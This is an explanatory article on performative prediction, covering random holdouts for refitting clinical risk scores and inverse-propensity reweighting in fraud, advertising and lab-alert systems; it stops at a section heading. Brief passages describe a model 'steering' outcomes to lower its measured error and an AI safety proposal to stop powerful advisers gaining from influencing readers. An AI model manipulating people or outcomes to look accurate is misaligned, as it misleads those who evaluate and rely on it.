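# Randomly withholding an AI's outputs to get feedback the AI has not influenced

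## How an AI's output changes the outcomes used to judge it

Random withholding is a way to get feedback on an AI system already in use. In a randomly chosen share of cases, the operator keeps the system's output from everyone who might act on it, then uses the outcomes to evaluate or retrain the system. This is needed because an AI in use changes the outcomes its operators use to judge it. A warning that works prevents the event it predicted, and a bank that blocks a payment never learns whether the payment was fraudulent. The AI can be anything from a simple statistical risk score to a system that answers questions in plain language.

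Pre-eclampsia is a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors use the ASPRE score, which estimates a woman's risk early in pregnancy, to help decide who should take it. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, consider what happens when someone updates such a score. Suppose a group of women has a 60% risk under ordinary care. The score flags them, their doctors prescribe aspirin, and only 2% develop the condition. An analyst later refits the score on recent records that include these outcomes, so the new score puts the risk for such women at 2%. Doctors who trust the new score withhold treatment, and about 70% of the women develop pre-eclampsia, compared with 60% under ordinary care without the score.

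Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration and concede that they are somewhat exaggerated. The example contains no arithmetic errors, though. The refitted score correctly describes the records, which are of women who took aspirin.

### The untouched outcome and the outcome under the model

For a patient with features x (her age, blood pressure and scan results), f(x) is the probability of the event when no score is in use. It describes the *untouched outcome*, meaning what happens in a case when nobody uses the AI's output. When a score guides decisions, the probability of the event is g(x), or more strictly g(x; ρ), where ρ is the score in use, because g changes with the score. In the example, f(x) is 60% throughout, while g(x) is 2% under the old score and 70% under the new one. A doctor deciding about aspirin wants f, since she needs to know how much danger the woman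 is in before anyone acts on the score.

Ordinary monitoring cannot give her that. Once the score is live for everybody, every new record comes from a patient whose doctor could see it, and is therefore a draw from g. A bigger database only gives a more precise estimate of g. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues write in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) that "we never observe what could have happened without intervention."

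One of their examples, EuroSCORE, shows how hard this makes it to interpret a model's drift. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In data on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, its average prediction was 5.6% in 2001, when the observed death rate was 4.1%. By 2011, the average prediction had risen to 7.6% and the observed rate had fallen to 2.8%. Better anaesthesia and surgery probably explain much of the gap, but surgeons may also have taken more care with patients the score flagged. The right correction to the score depends on how much each contributed, which cannot be determined from the death rates alone.

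If the hospital kept refitting the model in the pre-eclampsia case, the third score would presumably climb back to 70%, patients would get aspirin again, and the fourth score would drop. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler example, in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is above one half and 1 whenever it is below. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely.

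Milder feedback does settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function (the measure of error) is smooth and curved enough, and if small changes to the model cause only small enough changes in the data. The trouble is where it settles. In another of their examples, each case has a feature X equal to +1 or −1, and the untouched probability of the event is ½ + μX. The model predicts ½ + θX, and people's reaction to the prediction shifts the real probability by εθX. Each refit therefore gives

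θ_new = μ + εθ_old.

If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the untouched risk for a case with X = +1 is 70%. A model fitted before any deployment has θ = 0.2 and predicts this risk correctly. Successive refits give 0.24, then 0.248, and converge on μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, which means a prediction of 75%. By then 75% of those cases do have the event, because the prediction helps to cause it, so monitoring detects no error. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a later survey with the same main title, compares such stable points to echo chambers, since the data that a stable model generates can never be evidence against it.

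Ranking models by their live error can put the one that is right about the untouched outcome last. With the same numbers, that model (θ = 0.2) has an average squared error of 0.194 on the data that its own deployment produces, while the stable model has an error of 0.188. The lowest possible error is 0.183, from a model with θ = ⅓, which predicts 83% and thereby pushes cases towards outcomes that are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of reducing error *steering*, as opposed to learning.

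Reaching a stable score is no better when acting on a prediction makes the predicted outcome less likely. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated, with doctors treating in proportion to the score. The score might then stabilize at 30%. Doctors would treat the patient more mildly than the 50% untreated risk warrants, and that milder treatment would leave the risk at exactly 30%.

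### Three kinds of contamination

*Contamination* is the influence of an AI's output on the outcomes or judgements people use to evaluate or retrain it. It comes in three kinds, and one system can have all three.

A prediction can prevent the outcome it predicts, as when a warning of pre-eclampsia leads to aspirin treatment that prevents it, or it can help cause that outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that rations ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, by refusing it to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. A model gives 9% to a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital refuses her ECMO and she dies. After being retrained on such deaths, the model gives the next patient like her 0%. ECMO may by then have improved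 enough to save these patients, but the hospital's data would not show it because they never receive it. The paper also notes that if a model warns of septic shock and the staff prevent it, the warning looks like a false alarm, so models paired with the most effective treatments may appear the least accurate.

The output may also determine which outcomes anyone sees. Suppose a bank turns down an applicant on a model's advice. It never finds out whether she would have repaid, and its next training set contains only the loans it approved. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of the field, distinguishes this loop from the one in which a decision alters the outcome. When the bank refuses a loan, the repayment outcome is missing rather than distorted. The same bank can easily have both problems, since it may charge other risky-looking applicants a higher interest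 rate and so push some of them into default.

Finally, the output may influence the person who gives the rating. Doctors sometimes defer to an algorithm even when their own judgement would have been correct. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, calls this automation bias. If a hospital stores the doctor's verdict as the right answer for the next round of training, the model is judged partly against its own output. The guide is about bedside care, so applying its point to training data is a small inference. Video sites have a similar problem. When a recommendation model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the site displays it prominently, and the visitor clicks partly because it is prominent. The site then counts the click as evidence that the model was right.

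### Why the draw has to be random

According to Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, the operator has to create the comparison group on purpose. They rule out the easier option of treating patients whose doctors ignored the score as cases the AI did not influence.

Doctors who ignore a warning usually have grounds for it. Suppose 100 women all have a score of 60%. Half of them have a risk of 80% under ordinary care because of something in their history that the score does not take into account, and the other half have a risk of 40%. A good doctor notices this and gives aspirin to the 50 at higher risk. The untreated women then fall ill at a rate of 40%, so a score fitted to them is 20 points too low for the whole group. Suppose the hospital instead picks 20 of the 100 women at random and hides their scores from everyone. On average, ten come from each half, so their average risk is 60%.

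Real models show the same distortion. PREDICT estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, and one of its inputs is whether the person takes blood pressure medication. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) entered the details of a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the medication, and the estimate was 15%. When they changed only the medication entry to "no", it fell to 11%. The estimate fell because people on the medication tend to have a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk and which the model leaves out. The drop is therefore not a reason for her to stop taking the medication. Fitting a model only to people who don't take the medication would not fix this, because those people are healthier to begin with, and the estimate would again be around 11%.

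An analyst can try to adjust for such differences, but only for the ones that somebody wrote down. A lottery takes care of the rest, because it pays no attention to anything about the patient, recorded or not. Among patients with features x, the withheld cases are therefore an average sample of all of them, and their event rate estimates f(x):

E[Y | x, output withheld] = f(x),

where Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. This holds on average, so a small draw can still be lopsided by luck. It also assumes that the outputs shown in other cases have no effect on the withheld ones, which is not always true.

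The lottery removes only the AI's influence on outcomes, because doctors still treat patients whose outputs are withheld as they see fit. So f is the risk under ordinary care, which can be very different from the risk without any treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a well-known case in which researchers wanted to find pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. Their algorithm gave patients with asthma a low risk of dying, probably because hospitals had been treating those patients intensively. Sending them home because of that prediction could have killed some of them. Randomly withholding the algorithm's output would not have revealed the error, because the intensive treatment was the doctors' ordinary practice and did not depend on the algorithm.

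### Where the concern comes from

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast changes the activity it describes and so invalidates itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can allow for this. If R(ŷ) is the outcome that follows from publishing the forecast ŷ, and R is continuous, then some forecast satisfies ŷ = R(ŷ) and comes true after publication. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction of social events is always possible, and efficient to compute, however the predictions influence the data, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. Allowing for people's reactions doesn't help the doctor with the aspirin, because a forecast that comes true once people have reacted to it matches g.

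In medicine, Hilden and Habbema wrote in 1987 that a prognosis cannot be separated from the action it leads to. In 2019, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh extended this into a warning about updating models, predicting that prognostic models would become victims of their own success. In software engineering, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues on maintaining machine learning at Google, observes that a live model can influence the selection of its own future training data. It also describes a worse variant, in which two separate systems affect each other through the world, as when one picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews beside them. The paper briefly mentions two remedies, which are using some randomisation and shielding part of the data from the model's influence.

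The phenomenon is usually called *performative prediction*, a term that dates from 2020, when Perdomo and colleagues defined it as prediction that influences the outcome it aims to predict. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) recounts that the philosopher J. L. Austin, whose book on the subject appeared in 1962, coined "performative" for utterances that aim to bring about an action, in contrast with sentences that describe. A clinical warning fits Austin's sense well, because its purpose is to prevent the outcome it predicts.

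There are four main approaches to this problem. One is to keep a permanent *holdout*, a randomly chosen group from whom the operator withholds the output for a set period, and to fit each new version of the model to that group. Another is to randomise single decisions, for instance by letting through a few payments that the system would have blocked, and then to reweight the results by the known probability of each decision. A third is to withhold nothing and recover the missing outcomes by other means, such as causal modelling of who received which treatment and why. The fourth comes from AI safety research on powerful advisers that answer questions, and is to train them only on the answers that nobody read, so that they gain nothing by influencing the reader. Proponents of these approaches disagree about whether withheld cases escape the AI's influence, how many are needed to learn anything,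 whether it is right to keep a useful warning from someone who needs it, and whether any such design would still work for an adviser far more capable than today's.

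## The case for a permanent random holdout

The most direct remedy is to keep withholding the output from a random group for as long as the system is in use, and to fit every new version of the model to data from that group. Each person is in the group only temporarily. For example, a maternity service that used the ASPRE score would randomly select different women before each update and hide each woman's score for one pregnancy.

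Populations and medical practice change, and risks change with them, so a service cannot rely only on outcomes collected before launch. After launch, a service without a holdout cannot cleanly separate these changes from the effects of its own outputs. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues turn this into a mathematical argument for withholding outputs before every update.

### The strategies and their costs

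Suppose N people pass through the system per unit of time, and the operator can replace the score at regular intervals. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compare four strategies:

- Holdout: shortly before each update, the operator withholds the score from n randomly chosen people and fits the next score to them.
- No update: the operator keeps the original score throughout.
- Naive update: the operator refits the score to people whose doctors could see the old one. This is how the 60% risk in the pre-eclampsia example became a prediction of 2%.
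- Alternative: any other method whose estimate of the untouched risk stays wrong by some amount, on average over the period, however much data it has.

For comparison, they add an "oracle", a hypothetical operator who can see outcomes the AI has not influenced, yet withholds nothing from anyone. Even the oracle works from a limited sample and must keep using each score until the next update.

A strategy's excess harm is the number of bad outcomes beyond those that would happen under a perfect score. Each person without a score adds H to it on average, where H is the harm per person that a perfect score would prevent. Each person with a score adds λΔ, where Δ is the mean squared difference between the score and the untouched risk f, and λ is a constant that converts error into harm.

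The proofs assume that the untouched risk changes gradually and unpredictably, but enough to matter, and that the squared error of a score fitted to n people shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They also assume that people arrive at a constant average rate and that showing a score for one person doesn't affect those without one. The most demanding assumption is the formula λΔ, which implies that doctors do best when the score equals f and steadily worse as it moves away from f. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues show that the main conclusions also hold, with small changes, for a range of other curves relating harm to error.

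### Why naive updating keeps failing

The proof about naive updating follows a score and its successor through two periods. In the first period the score has error Δ and costs λΔ per person. It therefore prevents H − λΔ bad outcomes per person, which is the average gap between f and g, the risk with the score in use. The operator then fits the next score to g. That score misses f by H − λΔ on average, so its mean squared error is at least (H − λΔ)². Leaving aside drift and sampling error, the two periods together cost at least

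λ[Δ + (H − λΔ)²]

per person. This can't be zero. The first term vanishes only if the current score is perfect, and then the second term is H². A good score ruins its successor, because it prevents the events from which the successor would have learned. (If the score is so bad that it does more harm than good, the first period alone costs more than H.)

More data does not help, because the bound applies to each person and so the total cost of naive updating grows at least in proportion to N. The total cost also grows at least this fast with never updating, since f moves away from the original score, and with every method in the "alternative" category. In a simulation in the paper, the cost of the unchanged score climbs over time as risks drift, the cost of naive updating rises sharply, and the cost of the holdout strategy stays low except for spikes while the operator is withholding scores.

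### How the cost grows with the population

A holdout has three drawbacks. The held-out people go without a score, everyone else gets a score with some error left in it, and that score becomes less accurate before the next update. If the interval between updates is fixed, the holdout size n that balances the first two drawbacks is proportional to √N, where N is the size of the population. A population four times as large needs a holdout only twice as large, so the share of people without a score halves.

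Staleness doesn't shrink in this way. Every additional person uses a score that is equally out of date, so on a fixed schedule the total cost still grows in proportion to N. The paper's abstract gives a slower rate, N^(2/3), but this requires the operator to update more often as the population grows, with both the number of updates and the size of each holdout growing as N^(1/3). Ignoring constants, a population of a million would call for holding out 100 people for each of 100 updates, or 10,000 people in all, and few hospitals could revalidate a score that often.

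The comparison with the oracle is the more useful theorem for an operator on a fixed schedule. As N grows, the ratio of the holdout strategy's total loss to the oracle's tends to one, provided the interval is short enough and the holdout grows as √N. The loss from withholding becomes negligible compared with the loss from staleness, which even the oracle incurs. The other strategies' losses stay above the oracle's by a margin that no amount of data removes.

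These results assume that the untouched risk drifts. If it never changes, keeping the original score is slightly better than holding anyone out, though naive updating is still a mistake. The results also assume a model that can learn f. If the model's form is too simple, its error stops falling at some positive level, and the cost of the holdout strategy also grows in proportion to N, though the authors expect it to stay closer to the oracle than the other strategies do. A sudden shock, such as a disaster that invalidates a financial risk score, breaks the assumption of gradual change. No strategy can guarantee accuracy just after a shock, but a holdout at least gives the operator clean data for a reset.

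Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues go further and say that in general no method without a holdout can compete. They reason that the operator sees only g and the current score, so the assumptions constrain f only through a single equation about averages, which many functions satisfy. This argument is convincing when nobody knows who received treatment because of the score. They concede that other methods may have fewer drawbacks where records are richer or there is no drift, and people who want to recover the missing outcomes without withholding anything generally believe their records are richer. An operator could also prescribe exactly what doctors must do at each score, which would make the score's effect easier to work out. But doctors would lose their discretion, and in the United Kingdom the score would fall under the rules for medical devices.

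### The best size for a holdout

Choosing n for a single update is a simpler problem, and it needs fewer assumptions. Let k₁ be the average number of bad outcomes per person without the score, and k₂(n) the average with a score fitted to n people. These averages count every bad outcome, including those that no score could prevent. If n of the N people are held out, the expected total is

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

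Consider adding one more person to the holdout. She loses the benefit of the score, which is k₁ − k₂(n). Each of the other N − n people gains a little because the next score is slightly better. The slope of the total cost is the loss minus the gains:

ℓ′(n) = [k₁ − k₂(n)] − [−k₂′(n)](N − n).

As n grows, adding one more person to the holdout causes a bigger loss, because that person misses a better score. It also brings a smaller gain, because each extra record improves the score by less than the one before and fewer people remain to use it. The slope of the total loss therefore rises throughout and can cross zero only once. It is positive at n = N, where nobody is left to benefit, and negative at the start if a score fitted to almost nobody is no better than none. In that case, the total loss falls to a single minimum and then rises.

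The square root from the theorem reappears if the learning curve has the simple form k₂(n) = c + a/n, where c is the risk under the best score that unlimited data could give. Setting the slope to zero then gives

n* = √(aN / (k₁ − c)).

The holdout should be large when the score is hard to learn (large a) and small when going without the score is dangerous (large k₁ − c). It is also safer to make the holdout too large than too small, because each person beyond n* adds at most k₁ − c to the total, while each person short of n* can add much more.

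With some complex models, more data makes predictions worse for a while before they improve again. This pattern is called double descent, and it can give ℓ(n) two dips. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' software package, *OptHoldoutSize*, includes two algorithms for estimating n*. One assumes that k₂(n) follows a power law, an^(−b) + c. The other, called an emulator, fits a flexible curve and tracks the uncertainty in each part of it. In their simulations, the power-law algorithm was more precise when its assumption held. With double descent, the power-law algorithm chose a size between the two dips, far from the best one, while the emulator found both dips.

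Either algorithm needs some values of k₂(n), which are difficult to get. An operator could deliberately give some patients scores fitted to less data and count the bad outcomes, but that is expensive and hard to defend. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest learning how error translates into harm from only a few direct estimates, or from experts. The operator can then measure on existing data how error falls with n.

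### The ASPRE calculation

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply the method to the ASPRE score, with 400,000 pregnancies over the five years between updates. For k₁ they use a study of 8,875 women, 239 of whom developed pre-eclampsia. They infer that existing British guidelines would flag about 10% of women, and that these women would include about 20% of the cases. The untreated risk is then 5.4% among flagged women and 2.4% among the rest. If doctors give aspirin to the flagged women, and it leaves them with 37% of their untreated risk, the average risk without the ASPRE score is

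k₁ = 0.9 × 2.4% + 0.1 × 5.4% × 0.37 ≈ 2.35%.

k₂(n) depends on how well a new score, fitted to n women, picks the 10% of women who get aspirin. The authors had no access to the original ASPRE records, so they estimated the learning curve on synthetic data designed to resemble them.

The power-law algorithm gives a best holdout size of 12,684 pregnancies, with a 90% confidence interval from 10,811 to 14,556, and the emulator gives 13,313. The recommended holdout is about 12,000 pregnancies, or 3% of the total, taken late in the five years so that the next score is based on recent data.

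With 12,684 women held out, the risk is 2.354% in the holdout and 2.034% for women who get the new score, which means about 41 additional cases among the held-out women. The expected total for the whole population is 8,177 cases, compared with about 9,400 if no woman had a score. Holding out another 5,000 women would add fewer than 20 cases to the total, so making the holdout somewhat too large matters little.

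The inputs appear to overstate what the score is worth, however. In the study behind k₁, 2.7% of the women developed pre-eclampsia. For k₂(n) the authors start from the original ASPRE data, with 1,426 cases among 57,974 women, or 2.5%. That difference has nothing to do with the score, yet it makes up most of the gap between 2.354% and 2.034%. With the 2.5% rate in both places, k₁ would be about 2.15%, and the score would prevent roughly 1.2 cases per 1,000 women instead of 3.2. Going without it would be less costly, so the best holdout would be larger, perhaps 20,000 if the learning curve has the form c + a/n. (The paper is also inconsistent about aspirin: its text says that treated women keep 63% of their risk, while its formula uses 37%. This changes the gap only slightly.)

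The figure of 12,000 is therefore better taken as a demonstration than as a recommendation for maternity services. The general finding that a few per cent of a large population can be enough to refit a fairly simple score looks more reliable. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also use this finding to defend holdouts on ethical grounds, arguing that everyone gets a worse score without one.

### Why untreated patients cannot take the holdout's place

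Records of women who received a score but no aspirin cannot replace a random holdout, although many hospitals already have them and using them would avoid withholding any scores. Doctors choose whom to leave untreated, so these women are not typical. Even if they were, their risk would differ from f, because f is the risk under ordinary care without a score, where some women still get aspirin.

A more careful analyst might try to rebuild f from its parts:

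f(x) = P(event | x, aspirin) × P(aspirin | x, no score) + P(event | x, no aspirin) × P(no aspirin | x, no score).

She could ask doctors how often they would prescribe aspirin to a woman with features x if they had no score, and take the event rates from the records. Suppose the doctors say 30%, but such women always get a high score, so all of them now receive aspirin. Then 70% of the weight in f falls on what happens to these women without aspirin, and the records contain no such cases because the score has changed how doctors prescribe. If a few of the women do go untreated, it is probably because their doctors noticed something that nobody recorded, so their outcomes are a poor guide to how the others would do without aspirin.

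Members of the same research group faced this problem with a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions in Scotland. Nobody had planned for updates when the score went into use, and they had no holdout. They refitted the score to contaminated data and then gave each patient the higher of the old and new scores. This guards against underestimating risk but overestimates it for many patients. They considered it satisfactory for one update but untenable in the longer term. Under this rule, a patient's score can rise at each update but never fall, even when the real risk has fallen. They advise deciding how to update a model before deploying it.

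### Holdouts in commercial products

Consumer internet companies use much the same design for recommendation systems, advertising and other features. They typically withhold a feature, or a season's worth of features, from a few per cent of users for several months. They usually do this to measure the features' value, which only requires comparing average outcomes between held-out users and everyone else. Retraining a model requires more detailed data, because it depends on knowing the outcome without the features for each kind of user. A single holdout can serve both purposes if it is large enough.

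These companies already run randomised experiments all the time. In an ordinary A/B test, a company shows a new version of something to a random half of its users, often for a couple of weeks, and compares them with the other half. But each test compares the new version with the current product, which includes every feature launched before, so no test uses the product without those features as its baseline.

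Suppose a shop launches 20 features in six months, each of which raised purchases by 0.5% in its own test. Together they should have raised purchases by about 10%, but customers in a holdout that received none of them might buy only 6% less. Some features probably passed their tests by luck, others appealed to shoppers only while they were new, and several may have been competing for the same purchases. The long-term effect can also be larger than the tests suggested, since a recommendation system may improve as it learns about each customer. A two-week test will also miss slow harm, such as notifications that bring people back at first but annoy them into deleting the app months later.

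A holdout also gives the shop clicks that its recommendation model did not cause, because the model does not arrange the page for held-out customers.

The lost sales are fairly easy to estimate. If the features account for 6% of purchases and 2% of users go without them, the shop loses about 0.12% of its sales while the holdout lasts. On annual sales of $10 billion, that is about $6 million for a six-month holdout. Engineers also have to keep the old version of the product running, fix its bugs and check that each new release doesn't break it, which gets harder as the two versions diverge.

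For these reasons, companies often release their held-out users after some months and draw a new group. This spreads the burden and limits the upkeep. However, most people in the new group were using the features until the draw, so they bring any habits they formed while using them.

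## The case for randomising single decisions and reweighting

A holdout leaves the same people without an AI's output for weeks or months. The alternative is to randomise each decision separately, so that no fixed group has to go without. The system usually follows its normal rule but occasionally takes a different action at random. The operator logs the *propensity*, which is the probability that the system would choose the action it took in that case. When the outcome arrives, the operator weights it by one over the propensity, so if the action had a one-in-twenty chance of being chosen, its outcome counts twenty times.

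### One blocked payment in twenty

Stripe processes card payments for online businesses and uses a model to score each payment for the risk of fraud. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat about the company's methods, describes a team that trains such a model on nine months of payments and then blocks every payment that scores above 50. A year later the team trains a new model in exactly the same way, and it does much worse. Manapat attributes most of the drop to the first model having blocked the payments the second should have learned from, though fraudsters also adapt.

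The simplest remedy is to let through a random 5% of the payments that the model would have blocked. Manapat illustrates this with invented numbers, in which the model blocks payments that score above 50. Of a million payments, 900,000 score below 50 and go through, and 10,000 of these are fraudulent. The other 100,000 score above 50. Stripe lets 5,000 of them through, and 4,000 are fraudulent. Since one in 20 was let through, each of the 4,000 gets a weight of 20, which gives about 80,000 frauds above 50 and 90,000 in all. The model's precision, the share of payments scoring above 50 that are fraudulent, is 80%. Its recall, the share of all fraud that it catches, is 80,000/90,000, or 89%. An analyst who forgot the weights would calculate recall as 4,000/14,000, or 29%.

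The next model trains on the same weighted data. Each payment that the lottery let through has a weight of 20, each payment below 50 has a weight of 1, and blocked payments are excluded.

### Why the weights work

Suppose a log holds n cases. In case i, the system saw features xᵢ, took action aᵢ with propensity p(aᵢ | xᵢ), and got outcome yᵢ. Someone now proposes a new rule that would take action a with probability π(a | x). The inverse-propensity estimate of the average outcome under the new rule is

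V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / p(aᵢ | xᵢ).

To see that this is unbiased, take a case with features x and average over the system's random draw:

E[wY | x] = Σₐ p(a | x) × [π(a | x) / p(a | x)] × E[Y | x, a]

= Σₐ π(a | x) × E[Y | x, a].

The propensities cancel, leaving the average outcome the new rule would have produced. Using data logged under one decision rule to estimate how another would perform is called *off-policy evaluation*.

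The proof makes no assumption about how outcomes depend on x, so the operator doesn't need a good model of fraudsters or patients. The proof does require accurate propensities, which the operator knows from having set them, and it requires that every action possible under the new rule had some chance of happening under the old one.

If the new rule is "always withhold", only the withheld cases get weight, and the formula estimates the average untouched outcome. A holdout is roughly the special case where everyone has the same propensity and one draw covers a whole period. For any rule other than "always withhold", the estimate includes the effects that the rule's own outputs would have on people. This is useful to an operator choosing between two rules, but it does not measure the risk people would face without the AI.

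Manapat says that Stripe's method was inspired by a paper on advertising by researchers at Microsoft and Facebook, presumably *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2013). That paper describes a test of the idea on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. An ad appeared above the search results only if its score cleared a minimum called the reserve. For five weeks, on part of its traffic, Bing multiplied the reserves on each page by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. Bottou and colleagues then reweighted the resulting 22 million pages to estimate what the ads, clicks and revenue per page would have been if the reserves had been higher or lower throughout.

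They could check the estimates against a second slice of traffic, which ran with reserves about 18% lower over the same weeks, and the results closely matched. Compared with a third slice that had no randomisation, the random reserves slightly increased the number of ads above the search results, and the differences in clicks and revenue were not significant. The estimates leave out slower reactions. Bing made its random draws page by page, regardless of who was searching, so the data could not show whether people would tire of a page with more ads or whether advertisers would change their bids.

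### Steadier versions of the estimator

The weights average 1 over many repetitions, but in any one log they may come out a little high or low. The self-normalised estimator corrects for this by dividing by the total weight instead of by n:

V̂ₛₙ = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

This introduces a slight bias, which vanishes as the log grows, but it usually makes the estimate steadier. Suppose Stripe's lottery let through 5,100 payments by chance instead of 5,000, and 80% were fraudulent as before. The plain method would estimate 81,600 frauds because of the 100 extra payments. The self-normalised method would apply the 80% to the 100,000 payments that Stripe knows scored above 50, and still estimate 80,000.

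Self-normalising more than halves the standard error. If there are 80,000 frauds above the line and each has a 5% chance of getting through, the number that do has a variance of 80,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 3,800 and a standard deviation of about 62. The plain method multiplies that number by 20, so its standard error is roughly 1,230 frauds, compared with about 550 for the self-normalised method. Stripe sees every fraud below the line, so those frauds add no uncertainty. The recall of 0.89 therefore has a standard error of only 0.0015 with the plain method and 0.0007 with the self-normalised one.

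Manapat gets his error bars by bootstrapping, which means drawing rows from the log at random with replacement, recomputing precision and recall, and repeating this perhaps a thousand times. Both calculations assume that the payments are independent, which is probably false because a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row. Manapat deals with this by making one random decision for the whole checkout session, to let through or block every attempt in it.

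Self-normalising can also hide a gap in the data. Suppose a third of what the new rule would do never happened under the old one. The weights then average about two-thirds, so the analyst can see that something is missing. Dividing the weights by their total hides this shortfall and treats the missing third as if it resembled the rest. Bottou and colleagues reject the method because, they say, it gives wrong results when the log covers some situations poorly.

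The doubly robust estimator adds a model m(x, a) that guesses the outcome of each action:

V̂ᴅʀ = (1/n) Σᵢ [Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) m(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ(yᵢ − m(xᵢ, aᵢ))].

The estimate starts with the average outcome that the model predicts for the new rule, then uses the weighted log to correct the model's errors. This correction removes the bias even if the predictions are bad. Good predictions also make the estimate vary less, because the large weights then multiply only small errors.

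The estimate is called doubly robust because it comes out right in large samples if either the propensities or the guesses are right. After a real lottery the propensities are right anyway, so the only gain is precision. The extra protection matters more when nobody logged the propensities. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) compares decision rules for a health coach built on a language model, using logs of its conversations. The researchers had to reconstruct the propensities afterwards, which is much harder than recording them at the time. They warn that reconstruction can bias the plain and self-normalised estimates, and they use a doubly robust one to limit that bias.

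### Varying the propensity with the score

With a flat rate of 5%, Stripe's lottery differs little from a 5% holdout, except that a separate draw for each payment spreads the losses over many businesses. More importantly, randomising single decisions allows the rate to vary. A payment with a score of 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, so letting it through costs money and reveals little, whereas a payment with a score of 51 could easily be legitimate.

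Manapat therefore recommends a propensity that falls as the score rises. Stripe would let through many payments with a score of 51, fewer at 60, fewer still at 80, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at 100. He reasons that if the risk team budgets $10,000 a month for fraud it deliberately lets through, most of that should go to payments where the model is least certain. The propensity should not fall too steeply, because a single payment with a weight of 10,000 can change the estimates sharply.

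For each payment, the system logs the score, the propensity, what the model would have done and what the system did. Manapat's example comes down to four payments that went through:

| Score | Probability of going through | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | legitimate |
| 45 | 1 | 1 | fraud |
| between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | 4 | legitimate |
| 65 | 0.2 | 5 | fraud |

Under the current rule of blocking above 50, the payments above the line have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so the precision is 5/9, or 0.56. Fraud in the whole table has a total weight of 6, so the recall is 5/6, or 0.83.

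Stripe has never used a threshold of 62, but it can evaluate one from the same table. Only the last payment is above 62, and it is fraudulent, so the precision rises to 1 while the recall stays at 0.83. Lowering the threshold to 40 would catch all the fraud, with a precision of 0.6. Four payments are far too few to act on, but the calculation is the same for ten million. An ordinary A/B test compares only the versions the company has deployed, whereas Stripe can use this log to evaluate any number of thresholds and models, including ones nobody had thought of when it collected the data.

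### Withheld alerts in a hospital

*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) reports an early simulation of the same idea in medicine. Hospital doctors order many laboratory tests whose results are easy to predict. A model could identify these tests and recommend cancelling them, which would save money and spare patients a blood draw. But a cancelled test has no result, so the hospital can't check the predictions in which the model was most confident. The remaining tests are harder to predict, so the model looks worse on them than it would across all tests.

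The researchers trained models on Stanford patient records from before 2020 to predict whether three common blood tests (haematocrit, troponin I and sodium) would come back abnormal. They then simulated deployment on 10,000 tests of each kind from 2020. A test triggered an alert if the predicted probability of an abnormal result was very high or very low, and the researchers withheld some of these alerts at random. They gave tests with a withheld alert a weight of 1 divided by the withholding rate, and tests that triggered no alert a weight of 1.

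Corbin and colleagues measured performance by the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen abnormal test a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. With 5% of alerts withheld, the unweighted AUROC was up to 20% too low. They point out that a hospital might scrap a successful model because of such a figure. The weighted estimate matched the true value on average at every alert threshold they tried.

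They also varied the withholding rate from 99% down to 1%, with alerts set to appear when the predicted probability was above 90% or below 10%. As the rate fell, more results went missing and the unweighted AUROC moved further from the true value. The weighted estimate stayed correct on average but varied more, because at a rate of 1% each withheld case has a weight of 100.

Not every measure fails in this way. In a separate simulation with artificial data, Corbin and colleagues made the hard cases more likely to have a result. The unweighted AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.68, but the model still correctly appeared well calibrated, meaning that events happened as often as it predicted. In this situation, a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would see a false decline.

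The hospital simulation treats the result of every test with a visible alert as missing, even though real doctors would ignore some alerts and run the test anyway. Corbin and colleagues recommend discarding those results in practice too, because doctors' reasons for overriding an alert often go unrecorded and the propensity of those results is unknown.

### Adding noise instead of withholding

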